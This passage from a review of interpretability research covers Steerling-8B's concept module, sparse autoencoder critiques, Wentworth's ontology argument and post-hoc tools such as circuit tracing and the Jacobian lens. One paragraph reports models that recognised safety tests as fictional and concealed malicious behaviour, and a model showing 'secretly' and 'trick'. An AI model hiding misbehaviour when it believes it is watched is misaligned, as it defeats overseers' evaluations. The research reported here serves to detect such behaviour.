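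Madsen and colleagues also worried that a language model might give a fluent name to a cluster that no person would recognise as a concept. To test this, they listed the words unusually common in the chunks labelled with a concept. Nine people saw these lists for 100 concepts, without the original names, and wrote their own names. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent or noisy in 17%.

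In a second round, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. Names taken from other concepts averaged 2.72 when the concepts were close in meaning and 2.08 when they were close in subject. This is good evidence that the names usually fit the labelled text, though 34 concepts are only 0.1% of the library. The study doesn't test whether an activation inside Steerling-8B means what its name suggests, because the word lists come from the corpus, not the model.

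### Splitting a score into concepts

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer. For each position in the text, its last layer produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, the output layer uses this list to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability. Steerling-8B has a concept module between the two, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

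hidden state = named concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The module estimates an activation between 0 and 1 for each named concept. Each concept also has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds the results to get the first part. It computes the second part the same way from about 101,000 unknown concepts, whose meanings nobody specified. The residual is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unknown concepts contribute at any position.

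Because the output layer is linear, each concept makes a separate contribution to each token's score. Suppose the model gives the token "goal" a score of 3.0:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Sports | 1.2 |
| Finance | −0.3 |
| Everything without a name | 2.1 |
| Total | 3.0 |

These invented contributions add up exactly to the score. Halving the activation of "sports" while holding everything else fixed lowers the score by 0.6. But the named concepts together contribute only 0.9 of the 3.0 points, so 70% of the score comes from something other than the named concepts.

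The exact sum proves little, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. If the module had attributed "goal" to dentistry, the parts would still add up to 3.0. They also add up to the original hidden state, so any information in it can reach the output without passing through a named concept. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the constraint when it says the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The original concept bottleneck did this, but Steerling-8B has two other routes to the output. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual, but capability fell so much that they kept it.

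People have to interpret the unknown concepts after training, much as they do the features of a sparse autoencoder. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that seem understandable, including British spelling, "you" across six languages, and broken Unicode characters. The company never explicitly trained the model to learn these concepts, so people had to discover them.

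### Training the model to use the concepts

The arithmetic works for any choice of concepts, so training has to make the choice meaningful. The total loss has the same form as the formula with λ, but adds three penalties to the usual loss for predicting text.

The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. The labels apply to chunks, so they don't show which token expresses a concept. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine the activations within a chunk into the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for "sports", the combined probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.93, so one high activation is enough to match the label.

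The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to represent what the correctly labelled named concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalises named and unknown parts that vary together, since they may be storing the same information. Training also randomly drops the residual, so the model learns not to depend on it.

The module's early estimates are poor, so training at first replaces them with the correct labels. It gradually does this less often. By the end of mid-training, a final stage on 150 billion tokens, the model uses only the module's estimates.

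### Tracing outputs to words and training texts

Guide Labs also wants users to be able to find out which words in the input mattered. A natural way to do this is to remove a word and see how the score changes. If the score for "goal" falls from 3.0 to 1.1 without the word "striker", that word contributed 1.9. But the model has to receive something in the word's place. If it wasn't trained with that replacement, the change in score may only show how it reacts to unfamiliar inputs.

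Steerling-8B avoids this problem because it is a diffusion language model. During training, a mask token replaces a random share of the text, and the model has to predict the hidden tokens. The model learns that the mask means "no information at this position", so a missing word is a familiar input. The trained model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, starting each block fully masked and filling it in step by step.

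In practice, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients rather than removing the word outright. They move in small steps from the mask's embedding to the word's embedding and average how strongly the score responds along the way. Only the two ends of this path are inputs from training, although the paper describes the whole path as states the model was trained on. The blends in between don't correspond to any token.

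The model also comes with a search tool for training texts. The release post, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token it generates to its training data. Madsen and colleagues claim only that they retrieve training chunks that resemble the output, not that those chunks caused it. The stored representations of the training chunks come from a different model, so a small network first translates Steerling-8B's representations to match.

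### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. The definition always refers to a particular kind of explanation, such as a list of concept contributions.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output. |
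| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when somebody intervenes. |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for interventions of that kind. |
| Interpretation | Each concept's name and description accurately describe what the model's variable encodes. |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the remainder. |

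They call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. An explanation that attributed "goal" to dentistry could meet the first three, because removing the mislabelled concept would change the score by the predicted amount. But it would fail the interpretation condition.

The architecture guarantees nativeness, and it guarantees agreement for edits made directly in the concept module. The other conditions depend on how training went, so researchers have to measure them. The definition doesn't fix the tolerance or the required share, so a model with low coverage can qualify if its developers choose lenient values.

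### What the interpretability metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues report four metrics for the model before and after mid-training.

| Metric | Before | After | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | Lower |
| Concept independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | Lower |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 | Higher |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | Higher |

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 isn't by itself evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost every concept is absent from any given chunk. In the held-out evaluation, the labelling model assigned about 8 concepts per chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. The loss can still be useful for comparing models.

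Concept contribution is the share of a score, measured in absolute values, that comes from the concept module rather than the residual. It includes both named and unknown concepts. In the example above, suppose that 1.9 of the 2.1 unnamed points came from unknown concepts and 0.2 from the residual. The concept contribution would be (0.9 + 1.9)/3.0, or 93%, although named concepts supply only 30% of the score. A concept contribution of 0.876 therefore doesn't establish that named concepts supply most of a typical prediction's score.

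Known concept alignment is more informative about whether the names fit. For each concept in a sample, Madsen and colleagues list the tokens that its embedding boosts most, and a language model rates how well those tokens match the concept's name and description. Pretraining never directly rewarded this match, so the average rating of 3.73 is evidence that many embeddings acquired roughly the intended meaning. The later score is slightly weaker evidence, because mid-training included a loss that rewards concepts for producing their typical words.

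Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with concept modules, using amounts of computing power that spanned three orders of magnitude. All four metrics improved with scale, both in diffusion models and in ordinary models that predict the next token. Increasing model size mainly improved the concept and independence losses, while adding training text mainly improved alignment. The researchers also report that the capability lost by adding the module doesn't grow with scale.

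The trends predicted Steerling-8B's results reasonably well. Concept contribution was 0.876 instead of the predicted 0.915, and alignment was 3.77 instead of 3.87, while the independence loss was better than predicted. But longer training didn't steadily improve every measure. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then declined, and the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute that rise to heavier masking combined with less use of the correct labels. A developer therefore can't assume that interpretability will keep improving just because the text-prediction loss looks good.

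### Steering with named concepts

If a concept's embedding means what its name suggests, adding it to the hidden state should make the model write about that concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this method, which they call steering, on 72 random concepts. They scaled the embedding to a chosen strength and added it at every masked position from a certain layer onwards. A language model then gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for how well written it was.

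| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, pretrained model | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt, pretrained model | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, pretrained model | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. Steering raises the concept score from almost nothing to more than 1, so it clearly works. But it makes the writing worse, and describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance between the two scores in the pretrained model. About a third of the concepts never became active in the pretrained model's concept module, however strongly Madsen and colleagues steered, so steering failed their validity condition. They explain that the model had never encountered the kind of additions steering makes during pretraining.

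They therefore added four short phases to mid-training that trained the model to respond to steering. In a smaller experiment, adding these phases raised the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. Even after mid-training, steering balanced the two scores no better than prompting had before mid-training. The evidence supports the claim that developers can use named concepts to control a model, but not that this works better than prompting.

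Suppressing a concept takes more than subtracting its embedding from the output scores. When Madsen and colleagues did this with the embedding for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the embedding had been lowering their scores. They now avoid this side effect by subtracting only the part that makes words more likely, but the side effect shows that an embedding can affect words its name doesn't suggest.

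### Leakage

Madsen and colleagues, citing work on leakage by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender, which could easily happen if most sports articles in the training text were about men. The embedding for "sports" might then raise the score of "his" above that of "her". In an explanation of "his", "sports" would correctly appear as a contributor, and removing the concept would lower the score by the predicted amount. But a user checking the model for gender bias would see only the topic of sports, which seems harmless.

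Training encourages leakage because the text-prediction loss rewards any useful information, whichever channel carries it. Koh and colleagues countered this by training the concept estimates separately and always passing the correct concepts to the rest of the model. An activation set to 0 or 1 by the label can't carry extra information in its exact value. Steerling-8B has this protection only for part of its training, since by the end every activation is the model's own estimate.

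None of the four metrics measures leakage directly. The concept loss barely changes if an activation is 0.74 instead of 0.71, although the difference could carry information. The independence loss compares the named concepts as a group with the unknown ones, so it wouldn't detect gender information inside "sports". A more direct test would use texts that are equally about sports and check whether a probe can predict gender from the exact activation of "sports".

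### The unexplained transformer

The concept module contains about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Most of the rest belong to a transformer that computes the hidden state as usual, and the training doesn't make its neurons or attention heads understandable. Madsen and colleagues promise answers to specific questions about an output, but write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

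The explanations therefore cover only the last step of the computation. If the concept "sports" contributed to an output word, a user can find out which input words mattered, but not how the transformer got from those words to the word it chose. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing strings explains these intermediate steps, but only for one simple task, whereas Steerling-8B partly explains every output.

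This matters most when the same concepts fit both good and bad behaviour. Suppose a model gives false medical advice. The concept module might list "medicine" and "formal tone" both when the model is mistaken and when it represents the correct answer but writes something else. To tell these cases apart, researchers would still need post-hoc tools to study the transformer.

### An independent test

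In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether Steerling-8B's concepts could be used to correct its mistakes. They gave the February release 400 short medical cases, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless cases, so it could hardly distinguish hazardous cases from harmless ones.

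For each case, Basu and colleagues selected the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard and fixed their activations at values from 0 to 1. Among the cases written by doctors, the model had missed 85 hazards and detected 47. Surprisingly, the best setting was 0, which switched the hazard concepts off. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 of the 47 hazards it had detected. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and made the model miss 29 hazards it had detected. The difference between switching off hazard concepts and random ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues conclude that the changes came from disturbing the model in general, not from the meaning of the concepts.

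They also found that 99.92% of all concept activations were below 0.01. The selected concepts had an average activation of 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones, so they barely distinguished the two. This fits the suspicion that detection can be weak even when concept loss is low.

The steering result is harder to interpret. Switching off concepts that are already almost inactive is a tiny change, yet the model reversed more than half of its correct answers. Basu and colleagues sampled the baseline answers randomly, so many might have changed between runs anyway. They also overrode activations inside the module, whereas Madsen and colleagues add embeddings in earlier layers. And a model that can't recognise hazards is poorly suited to a test of error correction.

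Basu and colleagues had more success steering an ordinary model, Qwen 2.5 7B, along a direction they computed from its activations after training. At the highest strength, steering corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and lost only 4 of 65 correct detections. The two models differ too much for a fair comparison of the methods, but the concepts built in during training gave no visible advantage on this task.

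## The objection that the right structure must be discovered, not guessed

Sparse training and named concepts both require developers to decide something about a model's internals before training. Gao and colleagues decided that almost all weights should be zero, and Guide Labs decided which concepts to name. In November 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that such decisions are guesses, and that guessing won't produce models people understand.

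### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The world has a preferred ontology. Some ways of dividing it into parts and categories fit it much better than others, and a network trained on the world largely divides along the same lines.
2. An architecture or training objective that is supposed to make a network interpretable is a guess about that ontology.
3. The guess has many details, and each needs its own evidence. Evidence for the general idea doesn't settle them.
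4. A wrong guess produces a mess, and the mess reveals almost nothing about what the right guess would have been.

Wentworth concludes that developers have to discover the right ontology first, by studying the world or networks trained on it, because they won't reach it by trying out designs and adjusting the ones that fail. He compares such trial and error to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or at any existing map. The map will be wrong, and moving a few streets without looking won't fix it.

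His first example is the decision tree, which classifies things through a series of yes-or-no questions. Anyone can follow a small tree, so someone might propose building models from them. Researchers did this in the 2000s with random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Random forests perform poorly by today's standards, and although people could often find some understandable structure in them, they couldn't just read off what the parts represented. Wentworth thinks this is because the world doesn't divide neatly into decision trees.

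Sparsity is a better guess, and Wentworth agrees that there is a lot of sparsity in the world. But this doesn't show that developers should use an L1 penalty. Suppose a model could represent an input as either (3, 0) or (1, 1). An L0 penalty favours the first, with one nonzero value instead of two, while an L1 penalty favours the second, with a total of 2 instead of 3. The sparsity of the world also doesn't determine whether to make the activations, the weights or something else sparse, or which architecture to use.

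How hard it is to get the details right depends on the feedback developers get. Suppose an interpretable design requires 20 yes-or-no choices, which allows about a million combinations. If only the correct combination gives a readable model and the rest look equally messy, each failure rules out just one combination, so developers will need about half a million attempts on average. If each correct choice makes the model a little more readable, they can change one choice at a time and finish in about 20 attempts.

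Wentworth expects something close to the first case. He considers the objection that a preferred ontology should show up even when the guess is slightly off, so developers could start nearby and improve from there. He replies that anyone with feedback good enough to get that close would already have a much clearer picture than researchers do now.

### Why there might be a preferred ontology

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions while using completely different internal concepts. The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous. Yet concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before they heard it. Neural networks appear to represent many human concepts, and researchers have had some success in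 merging separately trained networks.

Wentworth and Lorell prove when such convergence is guaranteed. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, such as two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, the two parts are independent of each other.
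- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

The temperature of the gas meets both conditions. It can be computed from either region, and once it is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other. The theorem states that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, any mediating variable Bob uses determines its value. This is because Bob's variable must capture everything the two regions have in common, including the temperature. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from each region alone, which is the redundancy condition. The results also hold approximately when the conditions do.

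This supports the idea of a preferred ontology, but natural latents don't always exist, and the guarantee is weaker than interpretability researchers would like. If Bob's variable lists the position and speed of every molecule in one region, it determines the temperature, but no single entry in the list gives the temperature. A network could likewise contain a natural concept without any neuron or direction that represents it.

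### What crude guesses have achieved

One of the researchers who trained the weight-sparse models replied that a guess doesn't have to be nearly right to be useful. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on the crude guess that few features are active at once. That guess isn't enough to determine the true ontology, but SAE features seem closer to it than neurons are. If a guess had to be nearly right to help, SAEs should have found meaningless sparse patterns. Weight-sparse training adds a second crude guess, that features interact sparsely, and circuits that used to need many entangled SAE features became simple. The researcher proposes adding more constraints one at a time and checking whether each makes the model easier to understand.

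The evidence about SAEs is less favourable than this reply suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had used the output of each MLP layer, which mixes its neurons' contributions together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. The comparison measured only the circuits' size and faithfulness, so individual SAE features may still be easier to interpret.

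Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether readable features show that an SAE has found something real in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on a language model's activations while keeping one part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The rest of each SAE could still learn, so its features weren't entirely random. But an SAE can evidently score well without learning most of what it is supposed to discover.

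In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK type, which fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types 7–9%. The gap between TopK and BatchTopK strongly supports Wentworth's claim that details matter, because both enforce sparsity and differ only in how they do it. BatchTopK's failure would also have been hard to notice without knowing the true features, since it still explained about 67% of the variance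 in the activations.

If sparsity singled out one set of features, SAEs trained on the same model should learn the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of an SAE with 131,000 features and found that just 30% of the features were shared. TopK SAEs shared fewer features across runs than SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, although TopK did best on the artificial data.

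*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) partly resolves this. The features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The other features have little effect individually, but they reflect a structure that different runs recover and divide into different features. Guessing that the structure is sparse therefore seems to recover an important core and leave the rest undetermined.

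Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *Projecting Assumptions* that each type of SAE can find only concepts arranged in the way its design assumes, so it might miss others altogether. A TopK SAE, for example, assumes that every concept takes up the same number of dimensions, but language models seem to represent some concepts along a single direction and to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that the usual assumption that a concept is a direction also determines what counts as recovering one. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE that allows for concepts of different dimensions and more complicated boundaries between them, and it found concepts that other types had missed. They took these properties from earlier observations of trained networks, and so improved on a crude guess in the way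 Wentworth recommends.

The weight-sparse models are better evidence for the reply. They were built on the guess that few connections matter, which has nothing to do with quotation marks, yet they yielded much smaller circuits and an understandable algorithm for closing strings. Another researcher hadn't tried penalising the L0 of the weights because it didn't fit their picture of how networks compute, but conceded that the results were perhaps better than they had predicted.

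### How hard to push

Another reply concerns λ, the weight of the interpretability penalty. Deep learning works well because networks are free to develop their own ontology, which people may not find simple. If λ is small, the penalty changes little, and if it is large, the model performs much worse. The critic who describes this dilemma estimates that useful sparsity requires 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

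The same critic sees a possible way out, because a constraint should hurt performance only if it stops training from finding the true ontology. A correct guess would narrow the search and make the model more capable as well as more interpretable. The task loss could then provide some of the feedback that Wentworth thinks is missing, because developers could keep the constraints that lower the loss. But the critic also warns that developers would adopt such constraints to improve performance, and capability might grow before anyone understood the models well enough to make them safe.

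The two strands of DNA are complementary, so the same stretch can be read from either one. *Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, by an independent researcher, describes a DNA language model the researcher built to treat the two readings as equivalent. It reports that such models trained far faster than models without this constraint. The guess about structure was correct because biologists had discovered long before that the strands are complementary.

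In general, though, a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the features are wrong, because removing superposition from a network with too few neurons raises the loss even when the features are right. Gao and colleagues' gains from wider networks suggest that some of the increase in loss came from having too few neurons.

### A DNA model with unexpected concepts

The DNA model's builder spent a few months making its neurons easier to read by trying many activation functions (the nonlinear step in each layer), without adding a penalty to the loss. Many neurons came to correspond to recognisable concepts, but often not the expected ones. CRP and FNR are bacterial proteins that control genes by attaching to DNA at characteristic sequences 22 base pairs long. The builder had hoped for one neuron that detected CRP sites and another that detected FNR sites. Instead, the model had groups of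 neurons, with each neuron active at a single position within such a sequence. The model handled CRP sites well and didn't need a single direction to represent the whole site.

The most helpful tool in *Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, the Gram lens, doesn't look for sparse features. The paper demonstrates it on ESM-C, a protein model from EvolutionaryScale. The method takes the model's activations at each position in a sequence, subtracts their average, scales them to equal length, and displays how similar every pair of positions is. A feature that is on at some positions and off at others produces a grid, but an alpha helix, a coiled stretch of protein, produced diagonal stripes that repeated every seven amino acids. An SAE can find pieces of this pattern, but someone would have to collect every relevant piece to see the whole.

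The builder regards this experience as support for Wentworth, because it was necessary to see how the activations were organised without assuming the answer. But it also counts against him, because although the guess about a CRP neuron was wrong, the readable neurons showed how the model divides the sequence instead, which is much more than learning only that the guess had failed. The Gram lens also has limits. According to the builder, it wouldn't reveal whether an ordinary DNA model had partly learned that the two strands are equivalent. This is also one person's informal account, and the builder judged by eye how interpretable the neurons were.

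### A theorem about learning from data alone

A related mathematical result concerns disentanglement, which means giving each independent factor behind the data, such as an object's size or colour, its own place in a model's representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee this from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

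Suppose each image in a dataset shows a disc whose size *s* and brightness *b* vary independently, both following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define two other factors:

*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2  and  *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2

These also vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Someone could produce the same images, equally often, by choosing *u* and *v* at random and calculating *s* and *b* from them. The images alone therefore don't determine which pair generated them. If a model trained only on the images learns *s* and *b*, it has entangled *u* and *v*, since raising *s* by 1 raises both of them by 0.71. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to mix them into new factors that each depend on all the old ones, without changing the distribution of the data.

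The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible source of data, but, as Locatello and colleagues emphasise, it doesn't rule out one whose assumptions fit the real world. One such assumption is sparsity. An image with *s* = 1 and *b* = 0 has *u* = *v* = 0.71, so if *s* and *b* were usually zero, a preference for few nonzero values would pick out the original pair. Labels for the factors, as in training with named concepts, also distinguish the original pair from *u* and *v*.

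The theorem limits discovery as well as guessing, because no number of additional images would settle the choice between the two pairs. Researchers need some other kind of evidence, such as what happens when they change one factor and leave the rest alone. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't supply it. Their theorem shows that any two natural latents over the same observations determine each other, but the pair *s* and *b* and the pair *u* and *v* also determine each other. The result therefore fixes the information in a concept but not how to divide it into separate parts.

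The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Wentworth's. It argues that developers have to build in interpretable structure from the start because the data alone don't provide it. The theorem is compatible with both positions because it establishes that some assumption is necessary, but not whether developers should try out assumptions or gather evidence for them first.

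Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds. Each model compressed an image into ten numbers and reconstructed the image from them, with a penalty meant to keep the numbers independent. The researchers knew the true factors, so they could score how well each model separated them.

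The method accounted for only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together accounted for 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. These models produce an average for each of the ten numbers and add random noise to it. Stronger penalties generally made the noisy values less correlated, as intended, but for most methods they made the averages, which researchers use as the representation, more correlated.

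Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Quantities such as the reconstruction error didn't identify them. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59% of the time. In one respect this is worse than Wentworth's fourth premise, since developers might not learn that their guess had failed. But these were small image models, and researchers who study circuits can test an explanation without knowing the true factors, by intervening on the network.

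### The premise that carries the argument

The argument depends mainly on the claim that developers learn almost nothing from a wrong guess. Even if the world has one preferred ontology and no sparsity penalty describes it correctly, developers could approach it gradually if better guesses produced visibly better models. The weight-sparse circuits and the DNA model show that imperfect guesses can be informative, so the claim is too strong.

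The objection is harder to dismiss in a weaker form, which says that developers may see steady improvement on their measures without getting closer to the concepts the model uses, as the BatchTopK SAE shows. Interventions offer better feedback, because a wrong explanation tends to predict the wrong effect. But when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim ran a test of this kind, most nonzero weights failed it, even in sparse models. Wentworth's practical advice has more support than his claim about feedback, since Hindupur and colleagues' SAE and the DNA model's treatment of the two strands both succeeded by building in structure that researchers had already observed.

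Researchers could test the weaker version by training several weight-sparse models on the same data from different random seeds and comparing their circuits for the same task. If sparsity guides training towards a preferred ontology, the circuits should use similar intermediate concepts, and each further constraint should make them more similar. If the circuits are all small but use different concepts, their size probably comes from the constraint, and researchers can learn little about the world from it.

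## The case for analysing models after training

Wentworth's advice to study trained networks before building structure into new ones is an argument for post-hoc analysis. A more practical argument is that the models people most need to understand already exist, and their developers trained them for performance. A method that requires training a new model can't explain those existing models. Gao and colleagues accept that weight-sparse training can't fully explain the most capable models. Post-hoc analysis doesn't change the model, so researchers can start without persuading a company to accept a weaker one, and their tools, which weren't used in training, can still serve as held-out tests.

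Some of the best evidence that post-hoc methods work comes from Anthropic. Its researchers have used them on the company's Claude models and found structure that nobody had specified in advance.

### Tracing a prediction through a production model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trace the steps a model takes to arrive at its next token on a particular prompt. They use a variant of the transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. Training minimises the prediction error plus a weighted sparsity penalty. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, for which the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

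Replacing the MLP neurons with these features gives a model that is easier to study but less accurate. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy cases by including only prompts the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also compound from layer to layer. For any single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed and hold the attention weights at their original values.

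The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly, and the input to each of its features is a sum. An earlier feature contributes its activation times the weight connecting the two, so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.8. The researchers draw these contributions as an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

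In one example, the 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote that word's first letter in the right position. These features lead to another that promotes "DAG" as a whole. Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym that already has its N.

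The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which words the attention heads attend to, something their method doesn't explain. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one word to another, but not why.

One can test whether the graph is faithful by changing a feature and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across prompts, the changes were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. The exact match with the original model's output isn't evidence of faithfulness, because adding the errors back guarantees it, just as the residual guarantees that Steerling-8B's parts add up.

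Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The transcoder is trained only for accuracy and sparsity, so the researchers didn't have to guess beforehand that the model shares computation across languages.

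### Concepts a model hasn't put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same token and at all later ones:

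*J* = average of (change in final activations ÷ small change in activations at this layer)

They average over positions and 1,000 prompts. They then multiply an activation by *J* and pass the result through the model's usual output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens describe the activation.

Averaging across texts separates a direction's general effect from its effect in one context. Suppose that moving the activations in one direction raises the later score of "bug" by 0.5 in one text and by 0.3 in another. The average effect is 0.4, so the lens associates that direction with "bug". If another direction raises the score by 2 in the first text and lowers it by 2 in the second, its average effect is 0, so the lens does not associate it with "bug".

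Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but in its middle layers the lens found "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to give it hidden instructions.

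When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They compare these representations to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small shared store that many processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea with a plan for where to go shopping, which people can describe and reason with, unlike the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

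The most important results come from safety tests. While a model was taking these tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. Removing those representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed. In another model, trained to be prone to writing malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Developers who train with named concepts could include "fictional" in their list, but only if they guessed beforehand that it would matter in a safety test.

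However, the lens has its own built-in assumptions. It can only return single tokens from the model's vocabulary, and many concepts take several tokens to express. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it does not describe most of the model's features. Finding "trick" in the output is a good reason to investigate a model, but its absence is weak evidence that the model is safe.

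Gurnee and colleagues also used what they learned to design a new training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in similar situations even when no one interrupted it. Removing the ethical concepts that the training had added to the workspace largely reversed the improvement. This fits Wentworth's order of work, since the researchers studied how a trained model represents its reasoning before they tried to shape it.

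### What remains to be explained in a sparse model

A model trained for interpretability still has to be analysed after training. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit after an algorithm had pruned it. They removed nodes the algorithm had wrongly kept, worked out what the remaining nodes represented, and tested their descriptions by changing activations.

Their bracket-counting circuit shows how much this work can reveal. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested inside another list. The embedding of an opening bracket marks it in three residual channels. An attention head combines these into a single value that is high at opening brackets. The head's query is almost zero and its keys are constant, so it gives every token the same weight and averages that value over the text so far.

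A later head turns the average into a yes-or-no answer using an attention sink, an extra score that competes with the tokens for attention. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. When the average is high enough, the tokens get the attention instead, and the head makes two closing brackets more likely.

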